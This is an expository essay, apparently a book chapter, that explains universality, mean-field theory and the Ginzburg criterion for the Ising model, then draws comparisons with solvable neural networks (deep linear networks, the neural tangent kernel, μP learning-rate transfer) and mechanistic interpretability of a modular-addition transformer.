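We can divide a square lattice into blocks of three spins by three and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine do. The new spins also form a square lattice. We then look for an energy function that would make them behave as they do. It will usually have a different J, and perhaps some weak forces between spins that are not neighbours. Finally, we shrink the new lattice to a third of its size and repeat the procedure.

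The correlation length is roughly the size of the largest patches in which spins fluctuate together. Each step divides this length, measured in lattice spacings, by three. Above T_c the picture soon looks random, and below T_c it soon looks uniform. Exactly at T_c the correlation length is infinite and stays infinite after each step, so the picture becomes neither random nor uniform. The energy function settles into a form that further steps do not change, called a fixed point.

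Two models with different lattices, or with different weak forces between distant neighbours, can approach the same fixed point because each step makes those differences smaller. Distance from the critical temperature does the opposite and grows with each step. Write t for (T − T_c)/T_c, and suppose that a step with blocks b spins wide multiplies a small t by b^y. Repeating the step until t is about 1 requires blocks about |t|^(−1/y) spins wide in total, so the correlation length grows as

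ξ ∝ |t|^(−1/y)

The number y depends only on the fixed point, so every system that approaches that fixed point has the same exponent. This is called universality, and systems that share a fixed point form a universality class.

Averaging over blocks preserves the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the spins, so both still matter. A flat film stays flat, and spins that can point in any direction still can. The range of the forces also matters. Ising and colleagues note that even a chain can have a phase transition if the interaction between spins weakens slowly enough with distance. The attraction between xenon atoms weakens fast enough to count as short-range, and xenon's density can deviate from its critical value only by being higher or lower. Near its critical point, xenon therefore belongs in the same class as the three-dimensional Ising model.

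Ordinary iron does not behave like the Ising model, because its spins have only a weak preference for any direction, and the model that matches it has β of about 0.37. Ising's model therefore describes xenon better than the magnets it was invented for. However, iron can behave like the model in a film one atom thick. Christian Back and colleagues grew such a film on tungsten, where its magnetisation had only two preferred directions. They measured β = 0.13 ± 0.02 and γ = 1.74 ± 0.05, compared with 0.125 and 1.75 in the two-dimensional model. Their δ of 14 ± 5 also agreed with the predicted 15, but its large uncertainty makes this a weak test.

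Universality extends to some systems that are not in thermal equilibrium. In 1991 de Oliveira studied a model in which each site tends to copy the majority of its neighbours. This model has the same critical exponents as the Ising model, even though it does not follow the probability rule above.

The theory also shows that one early success was partly a coincidence. In 1961 Michael Buckingham and William Fairbank pointed out that the specific heat of liquid helium, at the temperature where it becomes a superfluid, had the same logarithmic form as in Onsager's solution, even though his lattice was two-dimensional and their helium was three-dimensional. Physicists now place superfluid helium in a different universality class, whose specific heat happens to look almost logarithmic. The match on this one quantity therefore did not show that the model represented helium.

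### What the model does not predict

The model by itself cannot predict the temperature at which a particular material changes phase. T_c is proportional to J, and physicists must get J from measurements or a more detailed theory. Xenon has its critical point at about 290 kelvin and argon at about 151, though they share the same critical exponents. The ratio kT_c/J also depends on the lattice, and is 2.27 for a square lattice and 3.64 for a triangular one.

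The exponents also apply only near the critical point, and we cannot tell from them how close a system must be. Fisher warned that the lattice gas fails at high density, where the exact distances between molecules matter. At low temperatures, the model leaves out the waves of slightly tilted spins that run through many real magnets.

The lattice can still matter despite universality. In *Emergence* (2025), McKenzie gives the example of a model in which neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions. On a square lattice, the spins can alternate like the colours of a chessboard. On a triangular lattice, three neighbouring spins cannot all be opposed, and the order disappears at every temperature above zero. The renormalization group explains why details do not affect critical behaviour within a universality class, but physicists still have to work out which class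 a material belongs to.

### Does the model explain anything?

Philosophers disagree about why such an unrealistic model can explain how fluids behave. One answer is that the model and the fluid share certain features, such as three dimensions and short-range forces, and that these produce the exponents. Batterman and Rice rejected this answer because a list of shared features doesn't explain why those features are enough and why all the others make no difference. In their view, the explanation comes from the renormalization group, which shows that the model and the fluid belong to the same class because their differences are irrelevant.

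Marc Lange replied in 2015 that belonging to the same class cannot make the model explanatory, because the relation is symmetric. Xenon and argon are in the same class, but xenon doesn't explain the behaviour of argon. He also argued that shared features can explain something even if they need an explanation themselves. For example, a spark can explain a fire whether or not anyone knows what caused the spark.

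Lange's objection about symmetry seems right, although Batterman and Rice could answer that the explanation lies in the argument about irrelevant details and that the model is only a convenient member of the class. They are more persuasive about what justifies using the model. In 1964 physicists knew that xenon and the Ising model had some features in common, but they had no good reason to think that the lattice didn't matter, and Fisher thought it did. The renormalization group gave them that reason. To apply it to a new fluid, however, physicists still have to check the fluid's dimension, symmetry and range of forces, which are the kind of shared features that Batterman and Rice wanted to play down.

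## Mean-field theory and its wrong critical exponents

When Fisher compared the Ising model with xenon in 1964, most physicists still described phase transitions with mean-field theory. This approximation assumes that each particle responds to the average of the others, and it ignores fluctuations. Solving the mean-field version of the Ising model takes only a page of algebra. The theory correctly predicts that a magnet loses its magnetisation smoothly at a critical temperature, but it gives the wrong critical exponents. Measurements on fluids had shown this by about 1900, but physicists kept the theory for another sixty years.

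### From many spins to one

A single spin in a magnetic field h points up with a probability proportional to e^(h/kT) and down with a probability proportional to e^(−h/kT). Its average value is therefore tanh(h/kT), which rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as the field increases. A spin in the Ising model also feels its neighbours, and their influence changes whenever one of them flips. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, applies Weiss's approximation of 1907 to this case. Each of the z neighbours is replaced by the average spin m, so the total field on the spin is zJm + h, and

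m = tanh((zJm + h)/kT)

The average m appears on both sides because the spins create the field that aligns them.

With no external field, m = 0 is always a solution. Two others, one positive and one negative, exist only if the right-hand side rises more steeply than the left near zero, which happens below the temperature given by kT_c = zJ. The magnet then settles into one of these two because they have a lower free energy than m = 0. Close to T_c the magnetisation is small, so we can use tanh x ≈ x − x³/3:

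m = (T_c/T)m − (T_c/T)³m³/3

Dividing by m and keeping the largest terms gives

m ≈ √(3(T_c − T)/T_c)

The exponent β is therefore 1/2, whatever the lattice.

The other exponents come from the same equation. Just above T_c, a weak field produces a magnetisation of h/(k(T − T_c)), so the susceptibility, which is the magnetisation per unit of field, grows with an exponent γ of 1. If the field acts at only one place, m varies with position and satisfies

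∇²m/z = tm, with t = (T − T_c)/T_c

This has the same form as the equation for the Bicoid protein in a fly's egg. The effect of the field fades over the correlation length, ξ = 1/√(zt) lattice spacings, so the exponent ν is 1/2.

These results are exact for a different magnet, in which every spin interacts weakly and equally with every other spin, regardless of distance. Mean-field theory in effect replaces the Ising model with that magnet.

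### How wrong the numbers are

| Exponent | What it describes | Mean-field theory | Ising model, two dimensions | Ising model, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | Fall of magnetisation | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.326 |
| γ | Growth of susceptibility | 1 | 7/4 | 1.237 |
| ν | Growth of correlation length | 1/2 | 1 | 0.630 |

The two-dimensional values are exact. For three dimensions, *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) worked out which exponents are consistent with the model's symmetries at its critical point. This narrowed ν to 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 and gave η as about 0.0363. The other two exponents follow from β = ν(1 + η)/2 and γ = ν(2 − η).

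The differences are large. At 1% below its transition temperature, the mean-field magnet has 17% of its full magnetisation, while the exact solution for the square lattice gives 69%. Above the transition, bringing the temperature ten times closer to T_c increases the susceptibility tenfold in mean-field theory, about 17-fold in the three-dimensional model and 56-fold in the two-dimensional one.

The transition temperatures are wrong too.

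| Lattice | Neighbours | kT_c/J in mean-field theory | kT_c/J in the Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | no transition |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.27 |
| Triangular | 6 | 6 | 3.64 |
| Cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.51 |
| Cubic, five dimensions | 10 | 10 | 8.78 |

Mean-field theory always overestimates the transition temperature, because a steady field aligns a spin more effectively than a fluctuating one with the same average. It also gives the triangular and cubic lattices the same transition temperature, because it accounts only for the number of neighbours and not for how they connect to one another. For the chain, it predicts a transition that does not exist, because its average field leaves out domain walls, and a single wall is enough to split a chain into two oppositely aligned parts.

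Mean-field theory even predicts a phase transition for two spins joined by a single bond. But the properties of any finite set of spins come from a finite sum of smooth exponentials, which cannot change abruptly at any temperature. Hendrik Kramers raised this point at a meeting in Amsterdam in 1937. According to Kadanoff's *Theories of Matter* (2010), the audience disagreed so much about whether statistical mechanics could describe a sharp transition that Kramers put the question to a vote, which reportedly split evenly.

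### Fluids and magnets

In 1873 Johannes van der Waals published a mean-field theory of fluids, which treats the attraction on each molecule as proportional to the average density. The theory predicts that just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference between the liquid and gas densities is proportional to (T_c − T)^(1/2). Van der Waals knew that this exponent didn't fit Thomas Andrews's measurements and that an exponent of about 1/3 did. Around 1900 Jules Verschaffelt stressed that more extensive data were also incompatible with the theory.

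In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight simple fluids, after dividing each by its value at the critical point, and found that they fell on nearly the same curve. The formula he fitted, which *Gas-Liquid Phase Transition in Statistical Mechanics* reproduces for the liquid, implies that

(liquid density − gas density)/critical density = 3.5 × (1 − T/T_c)^(1/3)

Van der Waals's theory gives 4 × (1 − T/T_c)^(1/2) near the critical point. At 1% below T_c, Guggenheim's formula gives a density difference of 0.75 and van der Waals's gives 0.40. Guggenheim's curve also fitted the data down to about 0.55 T_c, so the square root failed over a wide range of temperatures, not just in a tiny region that was hard to measure. *An experimental measurement of the coexistence curve and critical temperature* (2012) notes that the same form later described dozens of fluids, with constants that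 vary by fluid and a modern exponent of 0.3265 in place of 1/3.

Physicists found a similar power in magnets once they could measure close enough to the transition. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek used the magnetic resonance of fluorine nuclei to follow the ordering of spins in manganese fluoride, whose spins prefer one axis, and again found a power of about 1/3. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* collects later results on fluids, mixtures and magnets of this kind. Two of its values of β for fluids, 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002, differ by more than their stated errors, so at least one error was underestimated, but both values are far from 1/2.

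### Why physicists believed it

Mean-field theory was easy to solve, and most of its qualitative predictions were right. It explained why a magnet has two possible directions of magnetisation below T_c, why liquid and gas become indistinguishable at a critical point, and why different fluids behave alike when their temperatures and densities are measured relative to that point. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used van der Waals's mean-field theory of fluids to estimate helium's properties when he designed the apparatus that first liquefied it.

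The theory also seemed to have much independent support. After van der Waals and Weiss, William Lawrence Bragg and Evan Williams developed a similar theory of alloys in 1934. Physicists eventually had dozens of such theories for different materials, all of which gave β = 1/2.

In 1937 Lev Landau showed why they agreed. Near the transition, he wrote the free energy as a power series in the magnetisation, or in whatever quantity distinguishes the two phases:

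F = F₀ + a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴

Odd powers are absent because up and down are equivalent. The magnet minimises F, so below T_c

2a(T − T_c)m + 4bm³ = 0, which gives m = √(a(T_c − T)/2b)

Unlike the constants a and b, the square root does not depend on the material. It follows from assuming that the free energy is a smooth function of one averaged quantity. Van der Waals averaged the density, Weiss the magnetisation, and Bragg and Williams the arrangement of atoms in an alloy, but they all made this assumption. Their agreement on an exponent of 1/2 was therefore no stronger evidence for it than any one of the theories alone. Animal studies and early drug trials can similarly agree because they share an assumption.

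Landau's formula fails close to T_c because the true free energy is not smooth there. It might seem that the formula should be most accurate in that region, since m is small and the higher powers that he left out hardly matter. Landau knew that averages could mislead. He later criticised Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence for neglecting fluctuations, and Kolmogorov changed it.

The measurements alone did not overturn the theory. Kadanoff suggests this was because no theory gave a power other than one half, so dissatisfied physicists had no alternative to work on. Guggenheim did reject van der Waals's equation, but he kept the principle that fluids behave alike and did not conclude that the critical region needed its own theory. The exact solution in two dimensions was the first calculation from a microscopic model to give a different β, although a defender of mean-field theory could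 say that 1/8 was peculiar to two-dimensional systems. That argument became much harder to defend when Domb's group got values near 1/3 in three dimensions and the heat capacity of argon did not show the finite jump that mean-field theory predicts. A conference in Washington in 1965 brought these results together.

### Fluctuations at every length

To see what mean-field theory leaves out, we can write the product of two neighbouring spins as

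σᵢσⱼ = m(σᵢ + σⱼ) − m² + (σᵢ − m)(σⱼ − m)

The theory drops the last term, which is positive when both spins deviate from the average in the same direction. On the square lattice at the true critical temperature, m is zero, so the theory treats neighbouring spins as independent. In Onsager's solution, the average of σᵢσⱼ there is about 0.71, so neighbours agree about 85% of the time.

We can improve mean-field theory by treating small clusters of spins exactly and averaging over the rest, roughly as Hans Bethe did in 1935. This gives a better transition temperature, and it correctly gives no transition for a chain, but β is still 1/2. The method would repair the theory if only close neighbours were correlated, but near T_c there are patches of mostly up spins inside larger patches of mostly down spins, and so on up to the correlation length. However large the cluster we treat exactly, the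 correlations extend far beyond it once the temperature is close enough to T_c. The renormalization group succeeds because it deals with one scale after another.

### When the theory is safe

Arkady Levanyuk in 1959 and Vitaly Ginzburg in 1960 found a way to estimate when fluctuations are small enough to ignore, now usually known as the Ginzburg criterion. Take a block of the material as wide as the correlation length, in d dimensions. The block's magnetisation fluctuates, and the mean square of this fluctuation is about kTχ/ξ^d, where χ is the susceptibility. Mean-field theory is reasonable if this is much smaller than the square of the average magnetisation:

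kTχ/ξ^d ≪ m²

Close to T_c, and using the theory's own exponents, χ grows as |t|^(−1), ξ^d grows as |t|^(−d/2), and m² shrinks as |t|. The ratio of the left side to the right therefore varies as

|t|^(d/2 − 2)

In three dimensions this ratio is |t|^(−1/2), so moving 100 times closer to the transition makes the fluctuations ten times larger relative to the average. Close enough to the transition, they dominate and the theory fails. In five dimensions the ratio is |t|^(1/2), and the theory becomes more accurate as the transition approaches. Four dimensions is the dividing line, called the upper critical dimension. Above it the Ising model has the mean-field values of β, γ and ν, and at exactly four dimensions it has the same values with small logarithmic corrections.

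*Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) attributes mean-field theory's success above four dimensions to averaging over many nearby sites. The number of neighbours is only part of the reason, because the triangular and cubic lattices both have six but their exponents differ. The number of dimensions also determines how quickly fluctuations average out over a block. Although the theory's exponents are correct above four dimensions, its transition temperature in five dimensions is still 14% too high, and *Fisher's scaling relation above the upper critical dimension* (2014) argues that it does not fully describe how correlations vary with distance in a finite system.

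In three dimensions, the criterion also estimates how close to T_c the temperature must be before mean-field theory fails. If each spin interacts with all the others within a distance R, the temperature region where the theory fails shrinks as 1/R⁶, so doubling R makes it 64 times narrower. When R is large, each spin interacts with so many others that their fluctuations largely cancel. Theories of very wide neural networks rely on a similar averaging over many units. The estimate is rough, and *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) warns against treating it as an exact limit.

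The criterion compares two quantities that mean-field theory predicts, so physicists could have discovered decades earlier that the theory is inconsistent near T_c. By 1918, Leonard Ornstein and Frits Zernike had already worked out how the theory's correlations grow. The criterion would only have shown that the exponents were unreliable, not what the correct ones were. Mean-field theory correctly predicted the kind of transition but got the exponents wrong, and in practice physicists learned its limits only from better theories and more precise data.

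Mean-field theory's greatest success in three dimensions is with conventional superconductors, metals such as lead and aluminium that lose all electrical resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero. Their electrons form pairs, and each pair is so large that it overlaps with about a million others, so the average is an excellent approximation to their effect on it. *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns* (2014) estimates that the theory breaks down only when |t| falls to about (T_c/E_F)⁴, where E_F is the typical energy of the metal's electrons, expressed as a temperature. With E_F several thousand times T_c, that is about 10⁻¹⁴. For a metal with a transition at 10 kelvin, the theory would fail only within about a tenth of a trillionth of a degree of the transition.

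Superfluid helium has the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry as a superconductor, but its measured exponents are not the mean-field ones. A physicist could therefore have judged mean-field theory almost perfect or wrong, depending on which of the two they tested it on. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller discovered superconductors that work at much higher temperatures. In these materials E_F is only about one to ten times T_c and the pairs are small, so fluctuations matter over a range that experimenters can easily reach. The theory's decades of success with the older superconductors were therefore a poor guide to the new ones, but the Ginzburg criterion showed which difference between them mattered.

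## Neural networks that can be solved exactly: deep linear and infinitely wide networks

The only way to find out in detail how a language model's parameters will change during training is to train it. But a formula can describe a neural network's training from start to finish if the network is simplified in one of two ways. One is to remove the nonlinear function from every unit, and the other is to make the layers infinitely wide, where a layer's width is its number of units.

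Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve others compare deep linear and infinitely wide networks to the hydrogen atom and the Ising model in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect researchers to learn from these solvable networks what to look for in realistic ones, and say that any complete theory will have to agree with the solvable cases. They also admit that both kinds leave out important parts of deep learning, and that nobody has a general solvable model of networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters. Some of the paper's authors developed these models, which is a reason to check how well the models have predicted what real networks do.

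### Deep linear networks

Without the nonlinear functions, a network with L layers computes

output = W_L … W₂W₁x

where x is the list of inputs and each W is a table of weights. Multiplying the tables together gives a single table, so a deep linear network cannot compute anything that one layer could not. It still learns differently from one layer, because during training the weights in different layers multiply each other.

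Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case with one hidden layer, which is a layer between the inputs and the outputs. They split the task into independent components, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. If the network has to list the properties of living things, a strong component might be the difference between plants and animals, and a weak one the difference between two kinds of bird. The data determine each component's strength, s. Let a be the weight that connects the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight that connects the hidden layer to the output pattern. Gradient descent with small steps then gives

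τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts passes through the training data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The network has fully learned the component when the product u = ab equals s. If a and b start out equal, the two equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

where u₀ is the value of u at the start. While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so a stronger component takes off sooner. Growth slows as u approaches s. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.001 and u₀ is 0.001, and compare a component of strength 5 with one of strength 1.

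| Passes through the data | Strong component learned | Weak component learned |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 0.7% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 2% |
| 3,500 | 100% | 52% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 96% |

The loss falls, stays almost flat for over a thousand passes, and then falls again. A linear network with a single layer of weights would not have this plateau, because it follows the equation τ dw/dt = s − w, in which every component approaches its final value at the same relative speed. The second layer therefore makes the network learn the components in sequence, even though it does not expand what the network can compute.

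The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights keep the components from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that the solution was still a good approximation when they started from small random weights. They also trained a nonlinear network on the same task, which involved 32 items arranged like the leaves of a family tree. Its learning curves were similar, but they warned that the match probably depended on the problem.

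Parts of the result also hold in other nonlinear networks. Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants learn broad categories before narrow ones, and *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of this behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites several experiments in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before complex ones. Saxe and colleagues also found a way to choose the starting weights of linear networks so that learning time did not grow with depth. The same choice helped training signals pass through deep nonlinear networks.

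The order of learning has carried over to nonlinear networks better than the formula has. In a linear network, s determines exactly which component the network learns first and how much earlier it does so. For nonlinear networks, researchers have several competing definitions of a "simple" function, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists finding the right one as an open problem. Without an agreed definition, researchers can easily decide after training that whatever the network learned first was the simple part.

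### Infinitely wide networks

The other simplification keeps the nonlinear functions. If the parameters θ move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the network's output for an input x is approximately

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. This is still a nonlinear function of x, but it is a linear function of the parameters. A training step on another example, x′, moves the parameters along ∇f(x′, θ₀), so it changes the output for x in proportion to

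K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·∇f(x′, θ₀)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave K its name. It measures how much training on one input affects the output for another. They proved that K stays constant during training when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. For a squared-error loss, the network's errors then split into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), and we can calculate every rate λ from K before training begins. (Statisticians already knew this kind of learning as kernel regression.)

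An estimate like the one in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) shows why K does not change. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here φ is the nonlinear function, wᵢ are the weights going into unit i and aᵢ is the weight coming out of it. The weights start at random values, and the factor 1/√n keeps the sum of the units' contributions from growing with n. The same factor appears in the slope, so training moves each wᵢ by only about 1/√n. That changes the unit's contribution to the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n, or 1/n. If the changes from all n units push the output the same way, they add up to about 1. With 10,000 units, each wᵢ has to change by only about 0.01. As n goes to infinity, the change in each unit shrinks to zero, but the network can still fit its training data.

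An infinitely wide network of this kind therefore does not learn features. Its hidden units keep responding to the same patterns as they did with their random starting weights, and training only changes how the network combines those responses. Researchers call such training "lazy". In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) says that these networks behave much like networks with no hidden layers, and calls infinite width a toy model that breaks down for this reason.

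Lazy training may describe some situations well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites recent evidence that fine-tuning, in which developers briefly train a finished language model on new data, is nearly lazy. That would make sense because the model already has useful features.

### Testing the predicted rates

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested how well the kernel describes an ordinary network. They trained a small image network to tell dogs from horses and compared it with two lazy versions: the infinitely wide limit, and the linear approximation to the network around its initial weights. For all three, the share of misclassified images fell roughly as D^(−p), where D is the number of training images.

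| Model | p | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 10-fold |
| Infinitely wide lazy network | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Linear approximation at the start | 0.185 | 42-fold |

The gap remained when the width or the training method changed. Networks a quarter as wide had an exponent of 0.276, and networks 16 times as wide had 0.279. Tripling the learning rate gave 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262, which is closer to the lazy value but still above it.

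Vyas and colleagues chose a setup in which networks must become lazy at infinite width, and with a small training set they saw this begin to happen. The error first fell as they widened the network, then rose towards that of the lazy limit. The theorem applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually much smaller. The experiments covered only two binary image classification tasks, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the same gap appears everywhere.

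Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a solvable model in which features can change, to see when this improves the exponent. It is a two-layer linear network with a parameter that controls how fast the features change. When they are fixed and the network is very large, the loss after t training steps falls as t^(−q), where q is small if the starting features suit the task badly. When the features can change, the loss falls as

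t^(−2q/(1+q)) if q is less than 1

and as t^(−q), as before, if q is 1 or more. For a hard task with q = 0.1, the exponent rises to 0.18. Halving the loss then takes about 45 times as many steps instead of 1,024 times as many. For q = 0.5 the gain is much smaller, from 4 times as many steps to 2.8. Bordelon and colleagues think that real datasets are usually on the hard side of the line.

They found the same pattern when they trained nonlinear networks to fit curves and classify images. The exponent improved on hard tasks but not on easy ones. However, their model can only strengthen or weaken the features it starts with, and cannot create new ones. It is encouraging that even this improves the exponent, but we don't yet know whether large networks improve for the same reason.

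### How far the comparison with magnets goes

The lazy limit resembles the mean-field theory of magnets. Both are exact in an extreme case, mean-field theory when every spin interacts with every other and the lazy limit when every layer is infinitely wide. Both also give the right general behaviour, such as lazy networks improving as a power of the amount of data, but the wrong exponent.

The comparison is limited because the exponents of neural networks vary with the dataset and the design, whether or not the network is lazy. Nobody can reliably calculate them in advance, and a laboratory that used different images should not expect to find Vyas and colleagues' exponent of 0.307. By contrast, all materials in a universality class share the same exponents, so a few precise measurements could show that mean-field theory was wrong in general.

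The two approximations also fail for different reasons. Mean-field theory ignores fluctuations, whereas a lazy network falls short mainly because its features cannot change. Theorists can fix this while keeping the width infinite.

Roberts prefers to correct the lazy limit step by step, much as physicists added the repulsion between electrons to get from hydrogen to helium. He expands the network's behaviour in powers of 1/width. The first correction lets features change and grows in proportion to the number of layers, so its size depends on depth divided by width. This ratio is 0.01 for a network with 50 layers of 5,000 units. Roberts argues that the first correction captures the essential behaviour of deep learning as long as the ratio is small but not zero.

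It is unclear whether a few corrections to the lazy limit would be enough for a network of practical size, and the experiments give less reason for confidence than helium did. Theories of this type let K change but assume that similar higher-order quantities stay constant. Vyas and colleagues found that those quantities also changed significantly in their networks.

### A wide network that learns features

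To let the features change at infinite width, we can divide the output by n instead of √n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Each unit now contributes only about 1/n to the output. For the output to change by about 1, a typical unit also has to change by about 1, however many units there are. The learning rate has to be large enough to allow this. The network's output starts at zero, but its features develop during training.

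Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that the size of the output also matters in finite networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* repeats their experiment with a network of 200 hidden units trained to imitate one with three. Multiplying the output by 0.1 made the weights grow and gather around the directions that the smaller network used. Multiplying it by 30 left the weights almost unchanged, although the loss still fell. Infinite width is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to be lazy.

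In this second limit, the network's features change during training. Papers on neural networks often call it the "mean-field" limit, which is a fair name because each unit responds to the average effect of all the others, and a theorist only has to follow the distribution of units. But the name can confuse readers who remember mean-field theory for its wrong exponents, since they might assume that "mean-field" networks are the ones with unrealistic fixed features.

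### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The feature-learning limit led to a method that companies can use on very large models. The best learning rate usually depends on a network's size, and finding it by trial and error is too expensive when each training run costs millions of dollars. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to scale a deep network's starting weights and learning rates so that its features change by a similar amount during training at any width. They called this the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

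With Adam, the training algorithm that developers commonly use for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. A unit that adds up n inputs can therefore change by about n times the learning rate if these moves reinforce each other. To keep this change the same in a wider network, the rate for the hidden layers has to be

η = η_base / n

as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives it. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.008, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 8,192, which is 32 times as wide. A researcher can search for η_base on the narrow network and reuse it on the wide one.

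In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. With the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the network got wider, but with μP it stayed nearly the same. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 version of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the training.

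This was impressive, but it did not show that the settings were the best ones for the large model. Showing that would have required tuning the large model directly, which the method is meant to avoid. This is the extrapolator's circle again, although researchers can partly escape it by checking a series of intermediate widths.

Simon and colleagues compare this kind of work to the use of the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of a pipe to predict whether the flow will be turbulent. This seems a better precedent for μP than the hydrogen atom, because both methods carry only a narrow result from one scale to another. An engineer can test a scale model without solving the equations of flow, and a researcher can reuse a small network's learning rate in a larger one without knowing what either has learned.

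Researchers have since extended μP to deeper networks and to other designs, including networks that use only some of their parts for each input. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate under μP settles at a nonzero value as width increases, whereas with the standard scaling it drifts towards zero. The proof is for deep linear networks, so they now help to explain a method derived from infinitely wide ones.

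Even if the best learning rate converges as networks get wider, a small network is useful for choosing it only if its own best rate is already close to the large network's. In one experiment in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best rate approached 0.1 as the network got wider, then jumped at a width of 8,192. A researcher who had tested only narrower networks would have had no warning. The paper suggests that different ways of reducing the loss dominate at different widths. Dividing the second layer's rate by 50 mostly removed the problem and also lowered the loss, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

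Large models also train on more data than small ones, and μP adjusts only for width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer helped mainly early in training. To make the benefit last, developers also had to adjust weight decay, a setting that slightly shrinks the weights at every step. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (September 2026) still described longer training as a major challenge, and used linear networks to work out when transfer succeeds as width and training time grow together.

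The success of μP is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appeared, because only one of the changes μP takes from the theory mattered much in a later comparison, and most of the others made little difference. The change that mattered concerns the embedding layer of a language model, which looks up a list of numbers for each piece of text. This layer does not add up n inputs, so μP leaves its learning rate alone while lowering the rates of the hidden layers. Standard scaling uses one rate for every layer, so the embedding layer's rate becomes much lower in wide networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) compared 16 combinations of the differences between the two methods and found that the embedding learning rate mattered most. Standard scaling with a higher embedding rate transferred essentially as well as μP.

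## Small trained networks: do their mechanisms reappear in language models?

Theories of linear and very wide networks describe how training proceeds, but they explain little about how a particular trained network does its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out by examining a network's parameters and internal states. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares their work to biology and its own theory to physics. Interpretability researchers often begin with a network small enough to analyze completely, then look for the same mechanism in a language model.

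One reason to expect mechanisms from small networks to reappear in language models is that separately trained networks often end up with similar parts. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Chris Olah compares this to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins independently evolved echolocation. He calls it "universality", but the idea is looser than universality in physics, because there is no theory of which networks should resemble each other. The interesting claim is that two networks produce the same ability in the same way, since, as Olah points out, it isn't surprising that they both have it.

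A mechanism found in a small network can recur in a large one, either nearly unchanged or in an altered form. Sometimes only the method of analysis carries over, and researchers who apply it to the large network find a different mechanism.

### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 should give 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others, which it learned to answer only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

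They found that the network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It can then add two numbers by adding their angles, using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

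An ordinary clock works the same way, with 30° between neighbouring numbers. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, we start with angles of 300° and 90°. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, so the answer is 1 o'clock.

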